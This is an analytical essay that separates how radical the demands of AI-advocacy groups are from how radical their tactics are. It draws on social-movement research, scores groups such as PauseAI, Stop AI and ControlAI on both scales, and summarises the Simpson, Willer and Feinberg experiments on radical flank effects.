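# Radical demands and radical tactics in AI advocacy

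## What does it mean to call an advocacy group radical?

Advocacy groups that campaign on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much they ask for. Some want a temporary or indefinite halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable current systems. Others accept that development will continue and want specific rules for it, such as mandatory testing or liability for harm. The groups also differ in their tactics. Most lobby or publish, and a few have blocked the entrances of AI companies. People use "radical" to describe both demands and tactics, but research on earlier social movements gives good reason to treat the two separately.

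Demands and methods vary independently, and other movements have shown all four combinations. The Women's Equity Action League, an American group of the late 1960s and 1970s, made modest demands by conventional means. It coordinated complaints to the federal government about sex discrimination at colleges. The National Organization for Women (NOW) also used conventional means, but its demands were much larger. The political scientist Freeman (1975) describes a group that spent its first years on lobbying and court cases, while its founding statement called for a different concept of marriage. Two environmental activists, Ruby Montoya and Jessica Reznicek, used radical methods for a limited demand. In 2017 they confessed to destroying machinery and damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline, as Dasch, Bellm and colleagues recount in *The Radical Flank* (2024). The damage ran to millions of dollars,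 but stopping one pipeline is a small demand compared with ending the use of fossil fuels. The African National Congress (ANC) was radical in both demands and methods, since it sought the end of white rule in South Africa and had an armed wing. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, add that this wing was restrained and targeted physical facilities rather than white civilians.

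Freeman objected to the labels "reformist" and "radical" that people attached to the two branches of the women's movement. Some "reformist" groups had platforms that would have changed American society beyond recognition, while the "radical" groups did mostly educational work. She attributed the difference in methods more to training and structure than to belief. NOW's founders knew the courts, Congress and the press, so they sued, lobbied and gave interviews. The younger branch came out of the student and civil rights movements and distrusted formal organisation. Its small groups had no officers or national office, so they could run a bookstore or a discussion circle but could hardly mount a national campaign. If Freeman is right, a group's tactics may be better evidence of who founded it than of how much change it wants.

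### Measuring demands

Demand radicalism is how far a group's demands depart from current policy, as judged by a stated audience at a stated time. Chenoweth and Schock report that scholars commonly rank reformist demands as more radical than the status quo, and revolutionary or "maximalist" demands, such as removing a government or seceding from a state, as more radical than reform. This ranking is sound but coarse, because nearly everything that advocacy groups ask for in a democracy counts as reformist, including both a ban on small cages for hens and a ban on meat.

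There are three finer ways to measure how radical a demand is. An analyst can compare it with current law and count what would have to change, or estimate its concession cost, meaning what a government or company would lose by granting it. A researcher can also ask a sample of people how extreme the demand seems to them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) did this separately for agendas and tactics in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

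These measures can disagree. The complaints about colleges involved almost no change in policy, because federal rules already barred universities with government contracts from discriminating by sex, but revising hiring and pay could still be costly for a university. Stopping a single pipeline would barely alter national energy policy but would cost the pipeline's owner the whole investment. Survey ratings may not match either measure, since respondents seldom know the law or the company's accounts. Perceived extremity suits a study of public opinion, while cost is the better guide to whether a company will give in.

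How radical a group is depends on the audience and the date, so a definition should include both. *Radical Flank Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Haines, the sociologist who coined that term, defines radicalism by the legitimacy that relevant outside audiences grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) is the standard example of a moderate civil rights organisation, but *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's 1988 book, notes that people once called it radical too.

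NOW went through the same change within a few years. Abortion and the Equal Rights Amendment split the organisation in its first two years. Once those causes had become socially acceptable, Freeman writes, NOW deliberately looked for new causes to pioneer. In 1969 and 1970 Betty Friedan, its best-known founder, was trying to purge lesbians from the organisation, but in 1973 NOW resolved to support civil rights laws against discrimination by sexual orientation. People also disagreed at the time about whether NOW was radical. Younger feminists dismissed it as reformist, and many of its older members, who thought of themselves as radicals, resented being called that.

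The same gap can exist between voters and their representatives. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour a new tax in opinion polls, but only three members of a large legislature are willing to sponsor it. The proposal is ordinary to the voters but extreme to the legislature, and a campaigner who hears only that it is "radical" cannot tell which of the two needs persuading.

### Measuring tactics

Tactical radicalism is how far a group's methods depart from accepted political behaviour. The scale starts with conventional tactics, which are lawful and routine, such as lobbying, litigation, petitions, advertising and permitted marches. Nonviolent disruption is further along. It breaks rules or causes obstruction without harming people or destroying property, as a blockade does. Violence against people is at the far end. Chenoweth and Schock rank tactics in the same order, with direct action above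 conventional politics and violent action above nonviolent action.

Legality, disruption and harm are the obvious ways to judge how radical a tactic is, but they too can lead to different conclusions. When Rosa Parks stayed in her seat on a Montgomery bus in 1955, she broke the city's segregation rules and hurt nobody. Morgan, correcting the popular version of the story in her review, notes that Parks was sitting in the first row set aside for Black passengers when the driver told her to give her seat to a white man. Her refusal delayed only one bus. The boycott that followed didn't hurt anyone either, but it deprived the bus company of most of its Black passengers for a year. Parks's refusal was clearly radical when judged by legality, though the boycott was far more radical when judged by disruption.

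Property destruction makes studies especially hard to compare because researchers classify it differently. Chenoweth and Schock count an act as nonviolent if it is unarmed, goes outside normal political channels, and neither harms nor threatens the physical well-being of opponents or bystanders. Sabotage of an unattended pipeline would meet that definition, but Dasch and colleagues list sabotage among violent methods. On the scale used here, it falls between blockades and violence against people. Readers of a finding about "violent protest" should therefore check whether it involves violence against people or only property damage.

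Scholars also call groups radical for how they talk. Chenoweth and Schock treat this as a separate category, which covers violent rhetoric, an exclusive ideology and an unwillingness to compromise. None of these determines how radical a group's demands or tactics are. A residents' association can refuse all compromise over a parking rule, and a party can propose abolishing private property in mild language. Rhetoric matters mainly because it affects how audiences perceive the demands and tactics, which is a reason to record it separately.

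### What counts as success

Whether radicalism helps a cause depends on the result in question. A group may want support for itself, such as approval, members or donations. It may care more about support for its demand, whoever gets the credit. It may want attention to the issue. It may want to influence the elite response, meaning what officials, legislators, funders and companies do about the group, from adopting its demands to opposing it. It will usually also want to avoid repression, which includes arrest, prosecution, surveillance, force and other actions that make advocacy harder or riskier.

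A single event can affect these outcomes differently. A blockade might lead the news for a week, lower the public's opinion of the people who sat in the road, leave opinion on their demand unchanged, and end in thirty arrests. One researcher could report it as a success and another as a failure without either being wrong. Dasch and colleagues think something like this partly explains why published findings conflict, because some researchers measured a campaign's progress and others measured media framing, votes or public support. Their own measure combined willingness to join protests, give money and share posts, which are all forms of support for a group. A person could decline to do all three and still fully agree with the group's demand.

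Chenoweth and Schock call money, support and attention "process goals" and object that researchers have often treated them as the long-term outcome. A movement can gain all three in the short run and still fail to change the policy it targeted.

There is some evidence that goals and tactics bear on different outcomes. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, studied 292 national Black organisations active between 1955 and 1988. From a directory of associations they had a record of each organisation's main goals and activities, with 23 kinds of goal and 51 kinds of activity in all. For each year they calculated how varied the goals were, and separately how varied the tactics were, using the Simpson index:

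S = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of organisations in category i, and S is the probability that two organisations picked at random fall into different categories. If every organisation lobbied, S for tactics would be 0; if half lobbied and half sued, it would be 0.5. Greater variety of goals was associated with more protest, and greater variety of tactics with a higher chance of a desired policy change.

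This result justifies measuring the two things separately, but it is not a result about radicalism, because a movement whose organisations pursued twenty different modest goals would score high on variety and low on demand radicalism. The directory also listed only organisations with a national membership, so it would omit loose local groups like those Freeman described.

### The radical flank effect

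Few groups campaign alone, and one group's actions can change how people treat the others. The radical flank of a movement is the part that observers see as more radical than the rest, in its demands, its tactics or both. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease this flank causes in support for the movement's moderate groups.

Psychologists offer an explanation for each direction. Contrast occurs when people judge a moderate group more favourably because they compare it with a radical one. A campaign for better conditions on farms may look sensible to someone who has just read about a campaign to abolish animal farming. Assimilation occurs when people judge the moderate group less favourably because they associate it with the radical one. They may then see the campaign for better farm conditions as a respectable front for the abolitionists.

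A radical flank can also help the moderates without changing anyone's opinion of them. Disorder may create a crisis that the authorities settle by making a deal with the most acceptable people available. Chenoweth and Schock cite historians of American labour who found that employers and officials began to negotiate over collective bargaining and the eight-hour day only after more radical socialist unions had organised. A violent flank can also do harm, because a government may respond by repressing everyone and ordinary supporters may stay at home. Several of these processes can happen at once, so a study that measures only the final outcome may find no effect when two large effects cancelled each other out.

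Moderates have some influence over whether a group is called radical. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied organised women's campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. They found that open conflict within the movement helped because it let moderate women publicly distance themselves from the radicals and so appeal to politicians.

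The meaning of "radical flank" has changed since Freeman introduced it in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. She meant groups whose goals departed from those of most of the movement, such as lesbian and socialist feminists, and she argued that they gave NOW more bargaining power. Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used the term for violent groups that pursue the same goals as a mostly nonviolent movement. Freeman's groups are radical in their demands and Tompkins's only in their tactics, so evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to the other. Chenoweth and Schock avoid this ambiguity by using the term "violent flanks", and they state that their conclusions apply only to those.

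### Haines and the money

The most influential evidence for a positive effect comes from Herbert Haines, who published an article on the funding of the civil rights movement in 1984 and, four years later, the book that Morgan reviewed. Many people believed that Black militants had provoked a white backlash and so damaged the moderates. Haines tested this belief with funding data, reasoning that outside donors would have given the moderates less if the militants were hurting them.

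Haines ranked seven civil rights organisations from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He then collected figures on their income from outside sources, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government, for 1952 to 1970. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total climbed steeply in the 1960s, but the income of CORE and SNCC fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income.

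According to Morgan, 46 per cent of Haines's income data was estimated or missing. That is a large share, but it is less damaging than it sounds because much of the gap comes from SCLC and CORE, which would not open their full accounts, while the moderates' records were fairly complete. The backlash theory predicted that the moderates' income would fall, but it rose, although the cause of the rise is much harder to establish than the rise itself.

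One difficulty is that the ordering is a single line from moderate to radical, and an organisation could move along it by adopting more radical demands or more radical tactics. In the early 1960s SNCC and CORE wanted much the same things as the NAACP, chiefly integration and the vote, but stood out for their sit-ins and freedom rides. In 1966 both took up Black Power, which changed their demands. They did so during several years of urban riots, which were a change in tactics by people who mostly belonged to neither organisation. A donor who gave more to the Urban League in 1967 might have been alarmed by the ideology or by the riots, and the income figures would be the same in either case.

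Looking only at the years before 1966 doesn't isolate the effect of tactics, because the moderates' income began to rise in 1957, three years before students founded SNCC, so something else was already raising it. The effect of demands is no easier to isolate. The closest example of a flank with radical demands but not radical tactics is the Nation of Islam, which wanted a separate Black state and mostly kept out of demonstrations. Haines discusses it and the Black Panthers but, as Morgan complains, includes neither in his income data.

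Haines also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed in the midst of a racial crisis and which granted what the NAACP and the Urban League had wanted for years. He took this as a sign that officials, when offered a choice between radical and moderate demands, chose the moderate ones. The dates are evidence against giving Black Power or the largest riots any credit for these laws, since the Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. Nonviolent disruption fits the dates better as an explanation, though activists were also making separatist demands by then.

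Donors also had their own reasons for funding moderates. The Ford Foundation made its largest civil rights grants of the late 1960s to the Urban League and the NAACP, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Greater Diversity's *Funding a Social Movement* reports that Christopher Edley, a Ford programme officer, had visited SCLC, CORE and SNCC by 1965 and judged that none of them could lead the movement. His judgement fits the idea that moderates benefit from contrast with radicals, but he was assessing the groups' leadership, and neither CORE nor SNCC had yet adopted Black Power. The Rockefeller Archive Center also describes a general preference at Ford for established organisations working in education and law. A foundation with that preference might have funded the moderates even without a radical flank.

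Moderates' success could also cause a radical flank to form, rather than result from one. Simpson and colleagues observe that a faction may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention and support. They add that radical flanks usually combine radical agendas with radical tactics, and that earlier researchers had not tried to separate the two. Their own experiment tried to do so by varying each while holding the other fixed.

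## Where do the groups that campaign on AI fall on the two scales?

Groups that campaign on AI use only some of the combinations of demands and tactics that a researcher could give an invented group in an experiment. Most groups that want frontier development to stop use lobbying, lawsuits or lawful marches. One small group, Stop AI, has combined the most far-reaching demand with blockades. Groups that want narrower rules mostly work through legislatures.

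### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023. He took the idea from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, had published two months earlier. PauseAI is now a network of national groups with an international organisation. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, is legally separate. FLI has become PauseAI's largest funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

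In its current form, the network's main demand is a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". PauseAI (2025) wants this pause to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. An older version of the proposal was more exact about which systems it covered. PauseAI (2024) wanted to stop the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A system counted as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

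- it had more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations;
- its developers expected it to be more capable than GPT-4.

A fixed threshold like this becomes more radical each year. In March 2023 it would have held AI at the level it had already reached. By 2026 it would have stopped companies from training replacements for models that people already used every day. The newer wording avoids this problem by naming no model, but somebody would have to decide which systems are the "most powerful".

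PauseAI would be satisfied by a treaty that every member of the United Nations signs. The treaty would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Paused training could resume if developers could guarantee safety and there were strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem, roughly how to make an AI system reliably do what people intend, may have no solution. In that case, it wants the temporary pause to become permanent.

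A less familiar part of the proposal deals with a future in which dangerous models are cheap to train. PauseAI thinks governments should then consider limiting the publication of training algorithms and slowing the improvement of computer chips. Those measures would affect university researchers and the whole semiconductor industry, so they would be a far greater burden than stopping a few companies' training runs.

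The national groups ask for different first steps. PauseAI UK wants a global pause, but when it marched through London on 28 February 2026 it asked the heads of AI companies to support one publicly. In September it appealed to the government with a protest outside Downing Street. Its volunteers also hand out leaflets, give talks and run media campaigns, as Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes. In the United States, Elmore's group organised a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress in April 2026.

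PauseAI Deutschland asks the German government to start negotiating a treaty with other European Union members and partners such as Britain. Its *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that the group has been in contact with more than 100 offices in the Bundestag, the German parliament, since January, and that 153 professors signed an appeal for an AI safety agreement. Part of what the group wants is already close to a government minister's position. In September Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, proposed an international AI oversight body modelled on the IAEA. A pause would be a much larger step, and no member of the Bundestag had introduced a bill for one.

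PauseAI prohibits violence and rejects lawbreaking of any kind. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so the public doesn't associate it with extreme views.

### The split with Stop AI

Two of PauseAI's early activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to go further than the group did, and they founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes PauseAI's explanation that its leaders "did not allow" the two men "to do illegal direct actions". Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." In both accounts, which come from PauseAI's side, the quarrel was about breaking the law, but it is not entirely clear whether the founders left or Elmore expelled them.

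Stop AI has a rule of nonviolence. Its current leaders say the rule covers statements as well as actions, and moderators of its online forum have told a user that they would ban him for talk of violence. The two groups' rules therefore differ only on nonviolent lawbreaking.

Stop AI used such tactics in February 2025, when three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices until police arrested them. Its members also disrupted events held by people who share many of their fears. That same month, one of them climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the research on AI safety, and insulted the speaker and the audience. In April, a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has often warned about AI.

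On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (The SF Standard, 2025) reports that he took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, and Futurism reports that he continued for 30 days. Hunger strikes are hard to place on any scale of tactics because they are usually lawful and obstruct nobody, yet few people would call them routine politics. Protesters were still using the tactic on 2 December 2026, when Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the same building, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

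Stop AI has changed since its blockades, so descriptions based on its actions in early 2025 may be out of date. It removed both founders during 2025, and that November Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader in a dispute in which he suggested abandoning nonviolence. By April 2026 five people led the group jointly. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman they were concentrating on protests at the headquarters of AI companies in San Francisco.

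The split was about tactics, but the two groups' demands differ as well. Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag, AGI being artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. It wants a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than humans. At first, a pause and a ban would require companies to cancel much the same training runs. Later, though, a company under a pause could keep its researchers and data centres in the hope of starting again, while a company under a permanent ban would have to write off that investment. The demands also appeal to different supporters. Someone who expects scientists to solve the alignment problem in twenty years can support PauseAI wholeheartedly but has little reason to support Stop AI.

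This makes Stop AI a poor test of what blockades do to a group's reputation. If the public likes Stop AI less than PauseAI, the cause could be the blockades or its demand for a ban. Haines's income figures for the civil rights movement after 1966 have the same weakness.

### Stop the AI Race

The organisers of Stop the AI Race have one demand, that the chief executive of every major AI company commit publicly to "pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same". They announced it for a march on 21 March 2026 past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and told participants to expect a "peaceful, nonviolent march".

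Before the march, in September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, now an organiser of the group, went on hunger strike outside the London offices of Google DeepMind and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for the same commitment. On its event page for the march, Stop The AI Race (2026) called this "our" protest and noted that Hassabis had said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. He made the remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos, four months after the hunger strike, and could have held the view all along, so the order of events is weak evidence that the strike persuaded him, though it would be a remarkable success if it had.

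A few executives could satisfy the group with a few sentences. SFist (2026) complained that the organisers were not explicit about what a pause should accomplish, but the novelist Robin Sloan, who joined a later march, admired the demand because it was specific and somebody could conceivably meet it. He wrote that he would have stayed away from a march organised around the general idea that AI is bad.

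The demand has a logical gap, however. If every chief executive promises to pause on the condition that all the others do, they can all carry on training without breaking a promise, because the condition is never met. The promises would show that each company prefers a joint pause to a race, which is useful to know, but somebody would still have to set a date and check that everyone had stopped. The version that Sloan quotes applies only if every major lab in the world, presumably including Chinese ones, pauses "credibly", so an executive commits to little by making the promise.

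### Seeking a halt through lobbying and the courts

ControlAI makes a far-reaching demand without street protests. The group, which grew out of the AI company Conjecture, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly everything. In 2024 its director, Andrea Miotti, and three co-writers published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a 20-year prohibition that would require a treaty and laws in many countries.

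ControlAI has pursued this by advertising and lobbying. It flew a blimp over the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and has since persuaded members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Transformer reports that ControlAI doesn't organise demonstrations. A cross-party bill to prohibit superintelligence, the group's central demand, reached the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, though not necessarily because of the group's work.

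FLI also keeps to conventional tactics, chiefly open letters, lobbying and grants, but its demands have grown. In a letter of March 2023, it asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Unlike the pause, which would have expired by itself, the prohibition could last indefinitely, because either scientists or the public could withhold agreement. In *Chapter 8*, FLI's Anthony Aguirre (2025) had already proposed preventing companies from building even AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

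The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, asks for somewhat less. It plans to deliver the signatures on Team Human's *#TeamHuman* petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The petition calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which could mean a modest slowdown or a severe one.

Other campaigners have gone to court. On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

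A lawsuit is a very conventional tactic, but this one asks for much more than Stop the AI Race does. The marchers want executives to say that they would stop under certain conditions, while the plaintiffs want a judge to make them stop whether or not any other company does. Measured by how much the companies would have to give up, the lawsuit makes one of the most radical demands in the field.

### Groups that want rules while development continues

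Encode began in 2020 as a youth organisation led by Sneha Revanur, then in high school. It has worked mostly on state law. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and testing for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It then co-sponsored SB 53, a narrower bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. That law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Encode also filed a court brief in December 2024 supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company.

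Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former congressman Brad Carson, concentrates on Washington. In October 2024 it helped to organise a letter asking Congress to give the government's AI Safety Institute, which tested models, a permanent basis in law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the letter. In 2025 ARI campaigned against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. A legislature can grant these demands in a single vote, and AI companies can accept some of them.

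Pull the Plug, a new British group, is less comfortable working in committee rooms. It is mainly concerned with harms from current AI products, such as misinformation, surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres. On *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the page for its march of 5 December 2026, the group asks for regulation and "greater democratic oversight". This is a smaller demand than a pause but a vaguer one, so it is hard to know when the government would have met it.

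Pause groups and policy-focused groups have cooperated despite their division. Pull the Plug organised the London march of February 2026 with PauseAI. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI. So did the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation. Most of the endorsers are not pause groups.

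### How large were the 2026 rallies?

Street protests over AI have grown quickly. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only two people came to the group's first protest in 2023. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 at the London march in February 2026. The event page for the March protest in San Francisco lists 189 attendees, and Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. On 11 July, hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

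Interest rose sharply in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and another Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), a report on PauseAI UK's protest at Downing Street, took its headline from that estimate. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the group's campaign within days.

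Far fewer people attended the American events for which established news outlets gave numbers. About two dozen protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, a large software conference in San Francisco, on 17 September, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. On 20 October a new group called Irreplaceable held a national walkout to call for a freeze on AI development, so that the public and Congress would have time to set rules. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had launched the group in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people at the rally outside OpenAI, one of many across 50 American cities and campuses.

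The organisers counted about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November. The largest figure of the autumn, about 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November, has the weakest source. It comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, and Mills does not say where the rally took place. Mills also reports that hundreds joined the march that Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led to Downing Street on 5 December.

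The small turnouts in September and October do not necessarily mean that interest had faded since July. The July march was on a Saturday, while the two dozen people outside Dreamforce came on a Thursday morning, and Irreplaceable spread its supporters over many places. Signing up to a campaign online is also much easier than standing outside an office, so the tens of thousands of new PauseAI supporters and the dozens of protesters could accurately measure different levels of commitment.

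Crowd sizes are a poor guide to how many people support a particular demand. While planning a later coalition protest, Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half of the participants came from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. At the London march in February, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything", but said they shared the wish to slow down, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

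### Scoring the groups

The table below scores each group from the viewpoint of American state and federal lawmakers in early December 2026. A demand scores 1 if they have already adopted or accepted something of the same kind. A larger demand scores 2 if frontier development could continue more slowly, or would stop only if every developer agreed. It scores 3 if development would have to stop but might resume, and 4 if it would have to stop for good.

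A group's tactics score reflects the most radical method it has used or claimed as its own since January 2025. Lobbying, lawsuits, petitions and advertising score 1, and lawful marches and rallies score 2. Hunger strikes and other lawful acts outside routine politics score 3. Blockades and other nonviolent disruption score 4, and property destruction or violence would score 5.

| Group | Main demand | Demand score | Most radical tactic | Tactics score |
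|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Transparency and incident reporting by large developers | 1 | Lobbying | 1 |
| ARI | Federal testing of models; states free to regulate | 1 | Lobbying | 1 |
| Pull the Plug | Regulation and democratic oversight | 1 | Marches | 2 |
| Center for AI Safety | Global slowdown by international agreement | 2 | Petition | 1 |
| Stop the AI Race | Promises to pause if every other lab does | 2 | Hunger strike (2025) | 3 |
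| FLI | Ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public agree | 3 | Open letters, lobbying | 1 |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence for 20 years | 3 | Lobbying, advertising | 1 |
| Public Citizen and co-plaintiffs | Court order against developing the most advanced models | 3 | Lawsuit | 1 |
| PauseAI (global, US, UK, Germany) | Pause until safety and democratic control | 3 | Marches and rallies | 2 |
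| Irreplaceable | Freeze until the public and Congress set rules | 3 | Walkout and rallies | 2 |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban | 4 | Blockade (2025) | 4 |

Six of the eleven rows involve a halt or a ban, and in five of those the campaigners have kept to conventional tactics. This fits the gap Pho observed between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. No group in the table does the opposite and blocks roads or doors for a modest rule on testing or transparency, so evidence of how the public would treat such a group has to come from experiments or other movements.

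Some of the scores depend on which actions are counted. If only the 2026 actions described here counted, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race would both score 2 for tactics, the same as PauseAI. The demand scale is also too coarse to separate FLI from PauseAI, which both score 3. PauseAI's pause would stop training runs that companies are planning now, while a company under FLI's ban could argue that its next model falls short of superintelligence.

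The people who run AI companies would score some demands differently, because they start from their own stated positions rather than from American law. Hassabis said in January that he was open to a conditional pause. In June Anthropic went further and suggested a global pause on building the most powerful systems, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Measured from these two companies' positions, Stop the AI Race's demand falls from 2 to 1. OpenAI is harder to place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but discussing a slowdown is a weaker position than promising to stop.

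Opponents of the whole cause would probably not draw these distinctions. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, treated the September protests in San Francisco as the product of a manufactured scare. A reader who agrees that the danger is invented has little reason to care whether the marchers want a conditional promise or a ban. Opinion in Congress is also divided. Senator Bernie Sanders took up the pause groups' demand on 3 September in *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), but one senator's support is not enough to lower PauseAI's score for lawmakers as a whole.

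Scores can also rise again. The organisers of the March protest complained that in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. They gave this as a reason for wanting the new promises to be made publicly.

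## What happens when an experiment varies demands and tactics separately?

Nobody can tell from Stop AI's reputation whether people object to its blockades or to its demand for a ban. To separate the effects of demands and tactics, Simpson and colleagues described fictional organisations, varied the two independently, and asked Americans for their opinions. They first tested animal rights groups, with 1,116 participants, and then climate groups, with 1,656.

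Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first had either moderate or radical demands, which the researchers call its agenda, and either moderate or radical tactics. Each participant saw one of the four combinations at random. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which was moderate in both respects. Any difference in opinions of the second group between people who had read different versions of the first therefore had to come from the first group or from chance. The researchers call the first, variable group the "treatment faction" and the second, moderate group the "focal faction".

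### What the participants read

In the animal rights experiment, the variable group with a moderate agenda was Americans Against Animal Cruelty. It wanted better conditions on factory farms and encouraged people to eat less meat and buy it from farms certified cruelty-free. The variable group with a radical agenda was No Animals for Food, which wanted people to stop eating animals and using animal products altogether.

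In the moderate-tactics condition, the variable group held peaceful demonstrations, marches and teach-ins. In the radical-tactics condition, its members blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, and threw the blood and entrails of farm animals over streets and delivery trucks. Some of them advocated violence against farmers and meat producers. The moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, wanted to raise awareness of how farms treat animals. Its demonstrations consisted of singing, chanting and speeches.

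The climate experiment called the variable group Climate Action Today in all four versions, which removed a small flaw in the first experiment, where the name changed along with the agenda. The moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and building heating over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The moderate tactics were again marches and teach-ins. The radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The separate moderate group, Global Warming Warning, educated the public, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

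### The effect on the group itself

Radical demands harmed the variable group more than radical tactics did. In the animal rights experiment, average support on a seven-point scale was 4.46 when the group had moderate demands and 2.53 when it had radical ones. Support was 3.94 with moderate tactics and 2.99 with radical tactics. Participants also identified less with the group, meaning they felt less similar to its members, when either its demands or its tactics were radical. In the climate experiment too, both kinds of radicalism reduced support, identification and willingness to act for the group.

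To compare these effects with others, it helps to express them as standardised differences. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. For two groups of about equal size, a reader can recover it from the published test statistic:

d = 2t / √df

Here t is the test statistic and df is the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of participants. For the agenda, t was 18.52 and df was 1,115, so d is 2 × 18.52 / √1,115, or about 1.1. For tactics, t was 8.25 and d is about 0.5.

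These effects are large for a survey experiment. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who read about the moderate agenda will be more supportive than one who read about the radical agenda about 78 per cent of the time. For tactics, the equivalent figure is 64 per cent.

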